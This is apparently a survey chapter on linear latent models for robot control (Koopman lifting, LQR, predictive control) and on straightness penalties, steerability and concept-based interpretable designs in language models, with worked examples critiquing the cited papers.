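A model trained only to predict its own latents can be accurate but useless for control. Suppose the state has two coordinates, one that doubles at each step and one that halves. If the encoder keeps only the second, the model can predict the next latent perfectly, since z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t). A regulariser that spreads the codes out, such as SIGReg, does not prevent this, because the encoder can give the shrinking coordinate any spread. But a controller that uses this code has no information about the growing coordinate. The omission matters more when predicting many steps ahead, because after ten steps the missing coordinate is 1,024 times its original size.

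*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) demonstrates this failure with a simulated flexible arm that has to balance upright. The arm has 20 sections and a 40-dimensional state, but only one bending motion makes it fall. The researchers trained two models on 2,000 two-second recordings. Both used latent prediction and SIGReg, and one also used multi-step prediction. The latent dynamics were nonlinear, so the researchers linearised them at the upright position to compute a controller. With multi-step prediction, the arm returned upright even after starting with sections bent by up to 122 degrees. Without it, the model contained only motions that die out on their own, and the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

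Lutkus and colleagues also prove that, for linear systems, a model can always predict its latent states perfectly while leaving out the unstable motions, however long the prediction horizon. Training on decoded predictions only one step ahead can fail too, but a multi-step loss with a long enough horizon gives a controller that works on the real system, provided the latent space is large enough to represent every motion that does not fade by itself.

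### The linear-quadratic regulator

The main reward for a globally linear model is that the best controller has a formula. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises

Σ [x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t)],

where Q sets the cost of being away from the target, here zero, and R sets the cost of acting. If x = Cz, the best action is u = Kz, with

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

P = CᵀQC + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

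The second line is the Riccati equation, which standard software solves once, before the controller runs.

Shang, Cortés and Zheng (2025), in *On the Exponential Stability of Koopman Model Predictive Control*, apply this to the system

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.5 x₂(t) − 5 x₁(t)² + u(t).

Adding y = x₁² as a state makes the system exactly linear. With every cost set to 1, solving the Riccati equation gives u = −1.09 x₂ + 5.45 x₁². A controller based on a linear approximation at zero omits the x₁² term and uses u = −1.09 x₂, so it reacts to the disturbance only after x₂ has moved. The lifted controller cancels the −5x₁² term immediately, and slightly overcompensates because another push in the same direction will follow. In simulation, the lifted controller reached the target faster than the one based on the approximation. Because the lifting is exact, the lifted controller is the best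 possible one for the original nonlinear system at these costs.

Shang and colleagues prove a weaker result for an inexact lifting. If the one-step prediction error is at most a small enough multiple of the distance from the target, the state converges to the target exponentially fast from any starting point close enough to it.

### Failing the rank condition

This lifted system fails the rank condition for reachability. In the coordinates (x₁, x₂, y), B = (0, 1, 0), AB = (0, 1.5, 0) and A²B = (0, 2.25, 0), so the rank is 1 instead of 3. The regulator still works because x₁ and y decay to zero without control. It needs only a weaker property, stabilisability, meaning that the actions can control everything that does not decay. If x₁ grew by 10% at each step, no controller could bring it to zero, with or without a lifting.

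We should expect a lifted model to fail the rank condition. Most points in the lifted space, such as x₁ = 1 with y = 5, do not correspond to any state of the real system, so a controller does not need to reach them. Bartzioka and Khosravi show, in continuous time, that an exact lifting with more coordinates than the original state can never be fully controllable. Each of the columns B, AB, A²B and so on equals the Jacobian of the lifting times some vector in the original space, so if that space has n dimensions, the columns span at most n. For an exact lifting, it is therefore more useful to check whether the actions can move the original state to where it needs to go. A learned model that satisfies the rank condition in a larger space must be inexact somewhere.

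### Planning as a convex problem

The regulator ignores limits, such as the maximum force of a motor. Model predictive control can respect them each time it replans. With a linear model, all the predicted states over the horizon, stacked into one list X, depend linearly on the list of actions U:

X = a(z(0)) + GU.

The objective ‖X − X*‖² + r‖U‖², where X* is the desired path and r weights the penalty on large actions, is then a convex quadratic function of U. Bounds on the actions and on individual coordinates keep the problem convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The number of unknowns is the number of action dimensions times the number of steps, regardless of the size of the latent space, and G can be computed in advance. Obstacles can make the problem non-convex, because passing on the left and passing on the right may both be good plans while their average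 is a collision.

Lifting does not always improve much on an ordinary linear approximation. Shang, Cortés and Zheng compared the two for predictive control of a pendulum, with the sine of the angle as the only coordinate added by lifting. Both controllers kept the pendulum upright. The control cost with the ordinary approximation was 0.13%, 2.2% and 9.2% higher from three starting points progressively further from upright.

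### Scaling up to legged robots

In *Scaling Law of Neural Koopman Operators*, Abuduweili, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained neural Koopman models on six systems, from a single pendulum to a humanoid robot with 53 state variables and 23 actions. Their latent vector contains the physical state followed by 1 to 16 times as many learned features, so decoding only requires taking the first entries of the vector. The training data ranged from 1,000 to 140,000 segments of 15 steps.

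With at least 64,000 segments, more latent dimensions reduced prediction error on every system, but with 1,000 segments, they increased it on the humanoid and a four-legged robot. The researchers prove that, for a fixed set of features, a sample size proportional to κ log n is enough to control the sampling error. The number of latent dimensions is n, and κ, which is at least n, measures how strongly a few unusual states can dominate the fit.

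They also added two regularisers. One penalises correlations between learned features. The other, an inverse-control loss, requires that the action be recoverable from the part of the latent step that A does not explain:

û(t) = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ(z(t+1) − A z(t)),  loss = ‖û(t) − u(t)‖².

The table compares these models with EDMD using polynomials and with an ordinary nonlinear network of the same size. For the legged robots, the control score is the average number of steps before the joints strayed too far from a reference movement. For the arm, it is the error in tracing a figure of eight.

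| Measurement | EDMD | Nonlinear network | Koopman | Koopman with both regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, prediction error | 0.541 | 0.385 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| Humanoid, prediction error | 0.271 | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.132 |
| Four-legged robot, prediction error | 4.288 | 0.163 | 0.204 | 0.208 |
| Arm, tracking error | 0.264 | 0.254 | 0.233 | 0.205 |
| Humanoid, steps survived | 42.9 | 5.4 | 61.4 | 64.9 |
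| Four-legged robot, steps survived | 95.1 | 1.6 | 66.4 | 98.7 |

The regularisers hardly changed prediction accuracy but increased survival time on the four-legged robot by 49%, mostly because of the inverse-control loss. The robot survived nearly as long with EDMD, even though EDMD's prediction error was about 20 times higher. Abuduweili and colleagues point out that EDMD fits B directly, whereas an ordinary neural Koopman model learns B only through its effect on predictions several steps ahead.

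The nonlinear network predicted the behavior of both legged robots most accurately but controlled them worst, a result that mainly reflects the planners. The linear models used the convex method, while the nonlinear network used a planner that picked from 1,000 random plans. The Koopman models also performed badly with that planner. A better planner for the nonlinear network might reverse the result, but it would need more computation.

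### Robots that make and break contact

Contact is hard for planners because the equations of motion change whenever a foot lands or a finger touches an object. *Koopman global linearization of contact dynamics for robot locomotion and manipulation* (O'Neill, Terrones and Asada, 2025) fits one linear model across all the contact states. It models contact as slightly springy, so forces change continuously.

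They first tested the method on a simulated rimless wheel whose spokes can lengthen and shorten. In ten 20-second trials, controllers based on the lifted model rolled it more than 15 metres on average. They retracted the front spoke before it landed, and from a standstill they rocked the wheel back and forth to build up momentum. Controllers based on local linearisation, or on A and B fitted without a lifting, could not keep it rolling consistently. The researchers attribute the failure without a lifting to a poorly estimated B. In a hardware test, a robot finger pushed objects across a table and moved around to the far side when it started in the wrong place. In simulated pushing, each control step took 5.2 milliseconds on average.

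O'Neill and colleagues present their constant B as exact for systems where the action enters linearly through a motor. This seems to conflict with the theorem of Shang and colleagues. If a finger at position p touches an object at position q, a springy contact force resembles max(0, p − q). The first action moves the finger, and the finger's new position then affects the object nonlinearly, so the object's position after two steps is not linear in the first action. The constant B is therefore probably a good approximation. Performance did not depend heavily on its exact form. The wheel still rolled without the correction for the lifted coordinates, and including the correction reduced control effort by 5%. Contact stiffness matters more, since prediction gets worse when surfaces are very hard.

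### Planning in microseconds

*μMPC* (Nath and Chou, 2026) uses the convex form to plan quickly. For a simulated quadcopter with a 128-dimensional latent space, its solver planned 100 steps in a median of 0.13 milliseconds on a desktop processor. The well-established solver acados took 0.29 milliseconds, and a recent method for nonlinear dynamics took 13.9 milliseconds.

Speed did not make the plans good. With the usual prediction losses, the quadcopter reached its goal in only 3.7% of trials when planning 75 steps ahead. Nath and Chou then added a control-recovery loss. For each demonstration, they compute the actions that the linear model would choose to reproduce the demonstrated path, and penalise the squared difference from the actions actually taken. They also tried adding data from the controller's own flights:

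| Training | Success, 75 steps | Success, 125 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| With the controller's own flights | 90.8% | 47.1% |
| With control recovery | 97.7% | 85.6% |
| With both | 97.5% | 95.7% |

All four models obey a linear equation exactly in the latent space, so the large differences between them come from how well that equation describes the effects of actions on the real system. Control recovery also reduced the condition number of the matrix G from 6,666 to 3,551.

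Nath and Chou also planned from images with a 2,048-dimensional linear world model. It succeeded in 94% of trials at moving a rope with two grippers and 62% on Reacher, compared with 24% and 4% for LeWorldModel. Planning took less than a millisecond, compared with about 0.8 seconds for LeWorldModel. The difference in speed is convincing, but the success rates are harder to interpret because the models had different encoders and the start and goal positions were random. LeWorldModel's standard tests instead take the goal from 25 steps later in the same recording. LeWorldModel also did much better on Reacher in Fu and Ning's tests than in these.

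### Where nonlinear models keep an advantage

Nonlinear models have the clearest advantage in predicting systems where the effect of an action depends on the state. Most robots are like this, because the same torque moves a bent arm and a straight arm differently. For these systems, a constant input matrix B causes an error that neither more data nor more latent dimensions can remove. Bartzioka and Khosravi prove that a driven Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a nonlinear spring, has no informative exact lifting with a constant B, even over a small region.

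Whether better prediction leads to better control depends on the time available for planning. A drone that must react within a millisecond may do better with a rough linear model and a plan that is optimal for that model. A planner that has a full second can use a nonlinear model to search for a plan. Locally linear and bilinear models fall between the two. They describe the effects of actions better than a linear model does, but need repeated optimisation.

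### Detecting a poor lifting

One-step error is a weak test, because errors build up over the horizon. If r(k) is the error the model makes at step k, the total error e follows

e(k+1) = A e(k) + r(k).

If a model makes a constant error of 0.01 per step in one coordinate, the total error levels off at 0.1 when A multiplies that coordinate by 0.9, but reaches 11.6 after 50 steps when A multiplies it by 1.1. Developers should therefore plot the error on new data against the number of steps, up to the planner's horizon.

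The test data need varied actions. Bartzioka and Khosravi split the one-step error into a part that is present without any action and a part proportional to the action, which vanishes when the action is zero. Recordings of a system left to itself can therefore look perfect while B is badly wrong. With a simulator, a direct check is to start from many states x, take one step with the action and one without, and compare

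E(f(x, u)) − E(f(x, 0)).

For an exact lifting with a constant B, this difference is Bu from every state. In the example with a push on x₁, the difference in y would be 2.8 from one state and −0.8 from another.

Two further checks are easy to run. First, decoding a predicted latent state and encoding it again should return the same vector. A prediction of x₁ = 2 and y = 7 would fail this check, because real states lie on the surface y = x₁². Second, if the real system has a motion that grows by itself, A should have a matching eigenvalue. The failed model of the flexible arm lacked one.

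The decisive test is to run the controller on the real system or a good simulator. Among Abuduweili and colleagues' Koopman models trained without the regularisers, prediction accuracy correlated strongly with survival, with rank correlations of 0.94 on the humanoid and 0.84 on the four-legged robot. Accuracy was a poor guide to survival when comparing different methods, as EDMD shows. A controller also takes the system to states that are absent from the training data, which is probably why adding the controller's own flights to that data helped Nath and Chou so much.

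With frequent feedback, a controller can perform well even if its lifting is poor. In Bartzioka and Khosravi's tests on the Duffing oscillator, encoding fresh measurements at every step improved tracking more than training the latent state to be easier to infer from measurements. Running the controller with less frequent updates shows how much its success depends on the model rather than on constant correction.

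## Straightness and linearity penalties in language-model training

A language model's latent vectors at one layer, joined in token order, form a path. Researchers can measure and penalise its turns as they do for latent paths in robot planning, although nobody chooses actions along it. In 2026, several groups added straightness penalties to language-model training. Most wanted higher accuracy from less data, and none tested whether the resulting models were easier to steer.

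### Paths that straighten without a penalty

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, took the steps from each word's latent vector to the next and measured the angle between successive steps for 8,408 English sentences. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the average angle fell by roughly 10 degrees between the first layer and the middle ones. For some sentences it rose again in the late layers, plausibly because the model has to turn its latent vectors back into words. An untrained copy of the network did not show this pattern. The drop was larger in bigger models and in models trained on more text, up to about 100 million words. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in Gemma-2-27B, with the straightest paths in layers 15 to 25 and a weaker effect for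 random text.

These paths are still far from straight. In the sentences that Hosseini and Fedorenko plotted, the path turned by roughly 100 to 120 degrees per token even in layer 20, so successive steps pointed partly backwards. Unrelated vectors would do much the same. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, as random vectors in a large space are, then

(x₂ − x₁) · (x₃ − x₂) ≈ −x₂ · x₂ = −1.

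Each step has length √2, so the cosine similarity is −½ and the angle is 120 degrees. Training therefore moves the middle layers only modestly away from chance.

Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that a model straightens its paths because it can then predict the next state by extrapolation. They acknowledge that they did not test this causally, and that slowly changing context could also produce straighter paths. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) came closer to a causal test in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They moved one token's latent vector in a middle layer by a fifth of the distance to the next token's vector, and repeated this in 300 directions. When they moved it within the plane of the two latest steps, sharper turns were associated with more uncertainty about the next word. They found no reliable relationship when they moved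 it in random directions or in the directions in which latent vectors vary most. This fits the extrapolation idea, but a move along recent steps also changes how much the vector resembles those of earlier tokens, so curvature may not be the cause.

King and colleagues also trained 12-layer models from scratch, some with a penalty on turning in layers 7 and 8 and others with a reward for it. All the models predicted new text about equally well. The straightened models' predictions were slightly less uncertain than ordinary models' on all three test datasets, and the bent models' predictions were more uncertain on two. The researchers compared uncertainty only on sentences whose paths had changed in the intended directions, and did not test whether the extra confidence was justified.

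### Semantic Tube Prediction

In February 2026, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, applied a straightness penalty to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. For each training text, their method (STP) picks three token positions s < r < t at random and takes the latent vectors h from the last layer:

L_STP = 1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s).

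Training minimises the next-word loss plus λL_STP. The extra cost is negligible because the network has already computed the three vectors.

The formula is the cosine curvature loss from world models, except that the positions need not be adjacent. Suppose a path goes through (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). Each step is at a right angle to the one before, so the penalty on adjacent steps is always 1. But if STP samples the first, third and fifth positions, it compares two identical steps of (1, 1), and the penalty is 0. Random sampling therefore penalizes small detours less when the overall direction stays the same. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, random sampling gave higher accuracy than a penalty on adjacent angles.

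STP's best-known result comes from fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to turn English descriptions into regular expressions, which computers use to search for patterns in text. Fine-tuning with STP on one sixteenth of the training examples gave about the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning on all of them, while ordinary fine-tuning became clearly worse with only half the examples. The smaller runs went through their examples proportionally more often, so STP needed less data but not less computation. STP also raised accuracy on five other datasets, including school mathematics and database queries, and in models from several families with up to 8 billion parameters.

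Huang and colleagues say the sixteenfold saving violates the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its training data. However, they measured the saving on one synthetic dataset during fine-tuning, while the best-known of those laws describe training from scratch on general text.

The penalty averaged about 1.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.6 when λ was 0.08. A random walk, whose steps are independent, has an average penalty of 1, while a series of unrelated points has an average of 1.5. The ordinary last-layer path is therefore closer to a series of unrelated points than to Brownian motion, the random walk to which Huang and colleagues compare it. A penalty of 0.6 still corresponds to a turn of about 66 degrees.

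### Where the geodesic hypothesis comes from

A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a surface. The geodesic hypothesis of Huang and colleagues is that texts and the latent vectors of an error-free model both follow geodesics on a smooth surface. If so, short stretches of these paths should be nearly straight, and any sideways deviation is noise that the penalty removes.

Huang and colleagues begin their argument by representing a text as one long vector with a slot for each token, and modelling its growth as a differential equation. They then apply the principle of least action from physics, under which a system follows the path that minimises a quantity called the action. Finally, they assume that the surface is smooth, so that geodesics are approximately straight over short distances.

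They assume the second step without arguing for it. The derivation begins "If the Principle of Least Action holds", and they do not specify what action a language model would minimise. Even in physics, the principle does not imply straight lines, since a thrown ball obeys it and follows a curve.

The derivation's first step conflicts with its conclusion. If every token has its own slot, a three-word text grows from (a, 0, 0) to (a, b, 0) to (a, b, c). The two changes, (0, b, 0) and (0, 0, c), are at right angles, as are the changes over any two stretches of text that do not overlap. The path is therefore far from straight. A network could still map it to a straight path in latent space, but the derivation does not show that it would.

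In the last layer, where STP acts, an exactly straight path would also prevent the model from writing normal sentences. Suppose h_t = h_0 + a_t d, where d is a fixed direction and a_t grows with every token. With γ(y) for the vector of word y, as before, the log-odds of "the" over "cat" are

(γ(the) − γ(cat)) · h_0 + a_t (γ(the) − γ(cat)) · d.

As a_t grows, this number can only rise or only fall, so which of the two words is more likely can change at most once. But a sentence such as "the cat saw the dog" has an article, then a noun, and later another article and noun, which requires more than one change. Useful values of λ are small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.08, which is consistent with this limit.

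Huang and colleagues treat the gains in accuracy as evidence for their hypothesis, but a penalty can also improve accuracy by preventing a model from overfitting a small dataset, whatever shape its paths would naturally have. They also interpret bent paths as noise, so their measurements could hardly have refuted the hypothesis. Other measurements do not support the hypothesis at the end of the network. Hosseini and Fedorenko found the straightest paths in the middle layers, and *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that, at the layer used for prediction, the path keeps almost none of its direction from one word to the next.

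The hypothesis is also supposed to explain concept directions, but a single line cannot provide the separate directions that steering needs. If "Paris", "France", "Rome" and "Italy" lie almost on one line, then Paris − France is parallel to Rome − Italy, as in word-vector arithmetic, but Paris − Rome is also parallel to both. Changing a capital to its country and changing one capital to another would therefore both mean moving along the same line.

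### Straightening the steps of a solution

Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, kept the STP formula but changed where it applies. Yuan inserted a marker after each reasoning step in worked solutions to mathematics problems, and penalised turns between the latent vectors at successive markers. To test how predictable the path had become, Yuan extended the latest step in a straight line:

ẑ(k+1) = z(k) + (z(k) − z(k−1)).

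The table gives the squared error of this prediction, divided by the squared length of the real vector, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Fine-tuning | Prediction error | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 68.8% |
| Next-word loss | 0.600 | 73.0% |
| Next-word loss and penalty at random tokens | 0.226 | 66.9% |
| Next-word loss and penalty at step markers | 0.006 | 73.0% |
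| Penalty at step markers only | 0.006 | 69.3% |

The penalty at step markers reduced the error 168-fold compared with the original model, while random sampling reduced it fourfold. This comparison is biased towards the markers, because Yuan measured the error at the positions where the marker version was trained. Accuracy is a more informative measure. The penalty at markers did not reduce accuracy, probably because it did not force the words within each step onto a straight path.

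In Yuan's experiments, random sampling lowered accuracy, although Huang and colleagues had found that it helped on GSM8K. The penalty's weight may explain the disagreement. Yuan set it to 1, apparently for every version, whereas Huang and colleagues found that 0.005 worked best on GSM8K.

A small nonlinear network reduced the prediction error by a further 3 to 12 times, which shows that the paths at the markers were smooth curves rather than exactly straight lines. Smoothness also did not distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. Yuan's forecasts extend several steps ahead but do not include actions. They predict where the path goes without intervention, and a planner would also need to know how an intervention changes it.

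### Limiting how far a path strays

In October 2026, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, objected that losses based on angles constrain the direction of a path but not how far it strays. Their method draws a line from the first latent vector of a segment, such as an answer, to the last. If e(t) is the part of h_t − h_start at right angles to this line, the relative deviation is

V(t) = ‖e(t)‖² / ‖h_end − h_start‖².

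The penalty discourages violations of the condition

V(t+1) ≤ cV(t) + τ,

where c is between 0 and 1 and τ is a small allowance. V starts at zero, so if the condition always holds, V never exceeds τ/(1 − c). With c = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 0.1, and the path stays within 32% of the segment's length from the line.

The objection holds for penalties on adjacent steps. A path that turns by 1 degree per token has a penalty of only 0.00015 at each step, but after 180 tokens it forms a semicircle. The middle of the path is then off the line between its ends by half the distance between them. The objection applies much less to STP, which can compare points that are far apart. For the start, middle and end of the semicircle, the STP penalty is 1. In general, if STP samples the two ends of a segment and a point between them, a penalty of L limits V at that point to L/(4(2 − L)). When L is 0.1,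 the point's distance from the line is at most about 11% of the distance between the ends. But most random samples do not include both ends, so STP limits this distance less directly.

ControlJEPA limits deviation relative to the distance between the segment's ends. This distance grew substantially in the best-performing setting, so a path could meet the limit without moving closer to the line. Nguyen and colleagues also let the condition fail at some tokens, because enforcing it fully would damage the model. For this case they prove that the average deviation is at most √((τ + L)/(1 − c)) segment lengths, where L is now the average value of their penalty. The penalty settled near 0.69, so with c = 0.95 this upper bound is at least 3.7 segment lengths, too loose to confine paths to a narrow tube. ControlJEPA's paths did stray less from the line than STP's, even in newly generated text, but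 the theorem does not explain why.

ControlJEPA was about 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on both GSM8K and a set of trivia questions. It was also more accurate than STP, by about 6 points on GSM8K and 4 on the trivia questions. Making the tube stricter by lowering c from 0.95 to 0.8 reduced accuracy from 86.8% to 28.7% in one test. Nguyen and colleagues generalize the problem with "the" and "cat" by proving that as a last-layer path approaches a line, all its next-word predictions come to depend on at most two numbers.

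### Linearity from one layer to the next

An earlier study found that a penalty could improve language models while making them less linear, but it concerned a different kind of linearity. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the latent vectors of the same tokens at successive layers. Let X and Y hold the vectors at one layer and the next, after subtracting their averages and scaling each set to a total squared length of 1. The linearity score is

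1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²,

where A can be any matrix. A score of 1 means that one matrix turns every vector at the first layer into the matching vector at the next. Models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families scored about 0.99.

Much of this score comes from the residual stream, because each layer adds a vector that is short compared with the one already there. If the added vectors are a tenth as long and no linear formula can predict them, a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged still scores 1 − 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99. The scores were significantly lower when Razzhigaev and colleagues looked only at what each layer added.

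They then trained models with 150 million and 650 million parameters on simple stories and textbooks, adding the penalty

λ Σ (1 − cos(h(l), h(l−1))),

which pulls each token's vectors at adjacent layers l−1 and l towards the same direction. One might expect this to make the layers more linear, but the linearity scores fell. The researchers suspect that the network compensated with more nonlinear processing.

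| Measurement | 150M | 150M with penalty | 650M | 650M with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on language-understanding tests | 41.1 | 42.8 | 43.3 | 46.1 |
| Average GPT-4 rating of stories | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

The gains were uneven, and each model did worse on some tests with the penalty. Because the penalty acts directly on the similarity between layers, the gains may not have come from reducing linearity.

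These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. Straightness compares different tokens at one layer, while the linearity score compares the same token at two layers. A layer that changes nothing has a linearity score of 1, even if the path across the tokens bends. A layer that cubes every coordinate is not linear, but it turns the straight path (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) into (1, 0), (8, 0), (27, 0), which is also straight. One network could therefore have straight paths and strongly nonlinear layers.

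Linearity between layers could make the effects of steering more predictable. If every layer after an edit multiplied each token's vector by a fixed matrix, the edit would change the logits by the same amount in every context. A linearity score of 0.99 does not show that layers behave this way, because their own computation is in their short output vectors, which barely affect the score. A penalty that makes this computation less linear might improve a model and also make edits less predictable, but Razzhigaev and colleagues did not test edits.

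### Why accuracy does not measure steerability

Huang, Yuan, Nguyen and their colleagues did not measure steering either. King and colleagues edited latent vectors, but in ordinary models, not the ones they had trained to be straighter. They also measured general uncertainty rather than a chosen concept such as anger or refusal.

Accuracy measures how well an unedited model performs, and data efficiency measures how many training examples it needs to reach that accuracy. Two models could have the same accuracy and data efficiency even if the same kind of steering vector works in only one of them.

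The penalties themselves give little reason to expect better steering. They compare steps only within a single text. If one text follows the direction (1, 0) and another follows (0, 1), both paths are perfectly straight, but the texts share no direction that could represent a concept. Steering also usually adds the same vector αv at every token, which moves the whole path without changing its shape:

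(h_t + αv) − (h_r + αv) = h_t − h_r.

The STP and ControlJEPA penalties at the edited layer are therefore the same with and without the edit, and training on them does not directly reward any particular response to the edit.

Huang and colleagues took the difference between the latent vectors for each English description and its regular expression. The directions of these differences had a simpler structure with STP than after ordinary fine-tuning. This resembles the mean alignment that predicts steerability in ordinary models. However, Braun's better-aligned prompts did not improve steering, and nobody has tried steering with the differences from STP.

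ControlJEPA might make some edits weaker, because it trains paths to return towards a line. If paths still do this when the model generates text, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, the effect of pushing one token's vector sideways could fade over the following tokens. With c = 0.9 and no allowance, V would halve in about seven tokens. The "control" in the method's name refers to this stability. Nguyen and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the geometry of the latent vectors, not to safe or truthful behaviour.

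## Language models whose outputs are linear in named concepts

A language model can be designed with built-in concept directions for steering, which a straightness penalty does not provide. Such a model scores each possible next word by adding up contributions from concepts, many of which people have named in advance.

Language models whose outputs are linear in named concepts build on two earlier designs. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first score an input on concepts that people chose, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the answer from those scores alone, often with a linear formula. A user can correct a wrong concept score and get a new prediction. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a regulariser to limit how much information the concept scores carry, and reports that accuracy then rose with every group of concepts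 that users corrected. Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, give each word several "sense" vectors and predict the next word from a weighted sum of the senses of the words so far. The senses' contributions add up exactly, but people have to inspect the senses to name them.

### From hidden state to concepts and back

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, combines named concepts with a sum of vectors. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. The model writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out fully masked, and the model fills in the positions one by one, beginning with those it is most confident about. Its 32 transformer layers produce a latent vector h for each position. An ordinary model would multiply h by an output matrix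 W to get a score for each word, but Steerling puts a concept layer in between:

k = σ(f(h)),  u = σ(g(h))

k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ,  û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

score of word y = h̄ · W_y

Here f and g are small networks, and σ maps each of their outputs to a value between 0 and 1. The list k holds the activations of 33,732 known concepts, which the researchers named before training. The list u holds the activations of 101,196 discovered concepts, which the network learns on its own. Each concept has a learned embedding vector (Kᵢ for known concepts, Uⱼ for discovered ones). The remainder ε = h − k̂ − û is the part of h that the concepts don't account for. In the finished model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active discovered ones are used at each position.

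The names come from an annotation system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, the researchers grouped the tags into concepts, and a smaller model then labelled the training text. To check that the names meant something to people, the researchers showed human annotators the characteristic words of a sample of concepts and asked how well various names fitted each concept. On average, Atlas names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar concepts.

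The network trains on the sum of four losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Word prediction | errors in predicting masked tokens from h̄ |
| Concept | mismatch between each label and 1 − Π(1 − k_c,t) |
| Reconstruction | ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖², where k̂* uses the true labels |
| Independence | covariance between k̂ and û |

Each label covers a whole passage, so the concept loss uses the probability that a concept appears in at least one token. If a passage has three masked tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for a concept, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The reconstruction and independence losses train only the discovered concepts, pushing them to represent information that the known concepts don't capture.

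### Two concepts and three words

A small example shows what the concept layer adds. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the model knows two concepts, law and food, with embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2). The output vectors are (2, −1) for "judge", (−1, 2) for "recipe" and (1, 1) for "order", which suits both courts and restaurants. In some context, law has an activation of 0.9 and food 0.2. The contribution of law to "judge" is then 0.9 × (2, 0) · (2, −1) = 3.6, and the other contributions follow in the same way:

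| | judge | recipe | order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3.6 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Food | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total from concepts | 3.2 | −1.0 | 2.2 |
| Remainder of (0, 1) | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Total with remainder | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without a remainder, "judge" has a probability of 72%. Setting the law concept's activation to zero leaves only the food row, and "recipe" becomes the most likely word at 51%. Calculating this change doesn't require running the transformer again.

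The last two rows show how a remainder can change the answer. If h is (1.8, 1.4), the concepts account for (1.8, 0.4) and the remainder is (0, 1). The most likely word is now "order", at 68%, although the concepts together favour "judge".

### What the remainder lets through

The remainder ε is defined as whatever part of h the concepts leave out, so h̄ always equals h when ε is included. The word scores are therefore the same as they would be without the concept layer, and the breakdown into contributions would be exact even if the concept embeddings were random. The breakdown is informative only if the remainder is small and the concepts match their names. To keep the network from relying on the remainder, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop parts of it during training, at a rate that starts at 10% and later rises to 30%.

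They measure the concepts' share of a word's score as

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|),

which averaged 88% after the main stages of training. This figure counts discovered concepts along with named ones, so it doesn't show how much the names explain. The absolute values can also flatter the concepts. If the known part contributes +5, the discovered part −5 and the remainder +1, the formula gives 91%, although the first two cancel and the remainder supplies the whole score.

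Removing the remainder would force everything through the concepts, but it lowered accuracy. In test models with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which described a concept layer without a remainder and reported only a small, constant loss of performance. In notes published with the model's code, Guide Labs calls ε a "small correction term", which understates its importance in the HellaSwag test.

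### The cost in capability

To measure how much the concept layer harms performance at equal compute, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, using amounts of compute that varied about a thousandfold. They conclude that the harm is small and stays fixed as models scale. In models that predict the next word, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.060 without the layer and −0.070 with it. In models that fill in masked tokens, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072.

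The concept layer has a fixed number of concepts, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks with size, so the steeper slopes are not evidence that concepts help large models learn. One would also expect the layer to reduce performance only slightly, because the remainder lets all of h reach the output.

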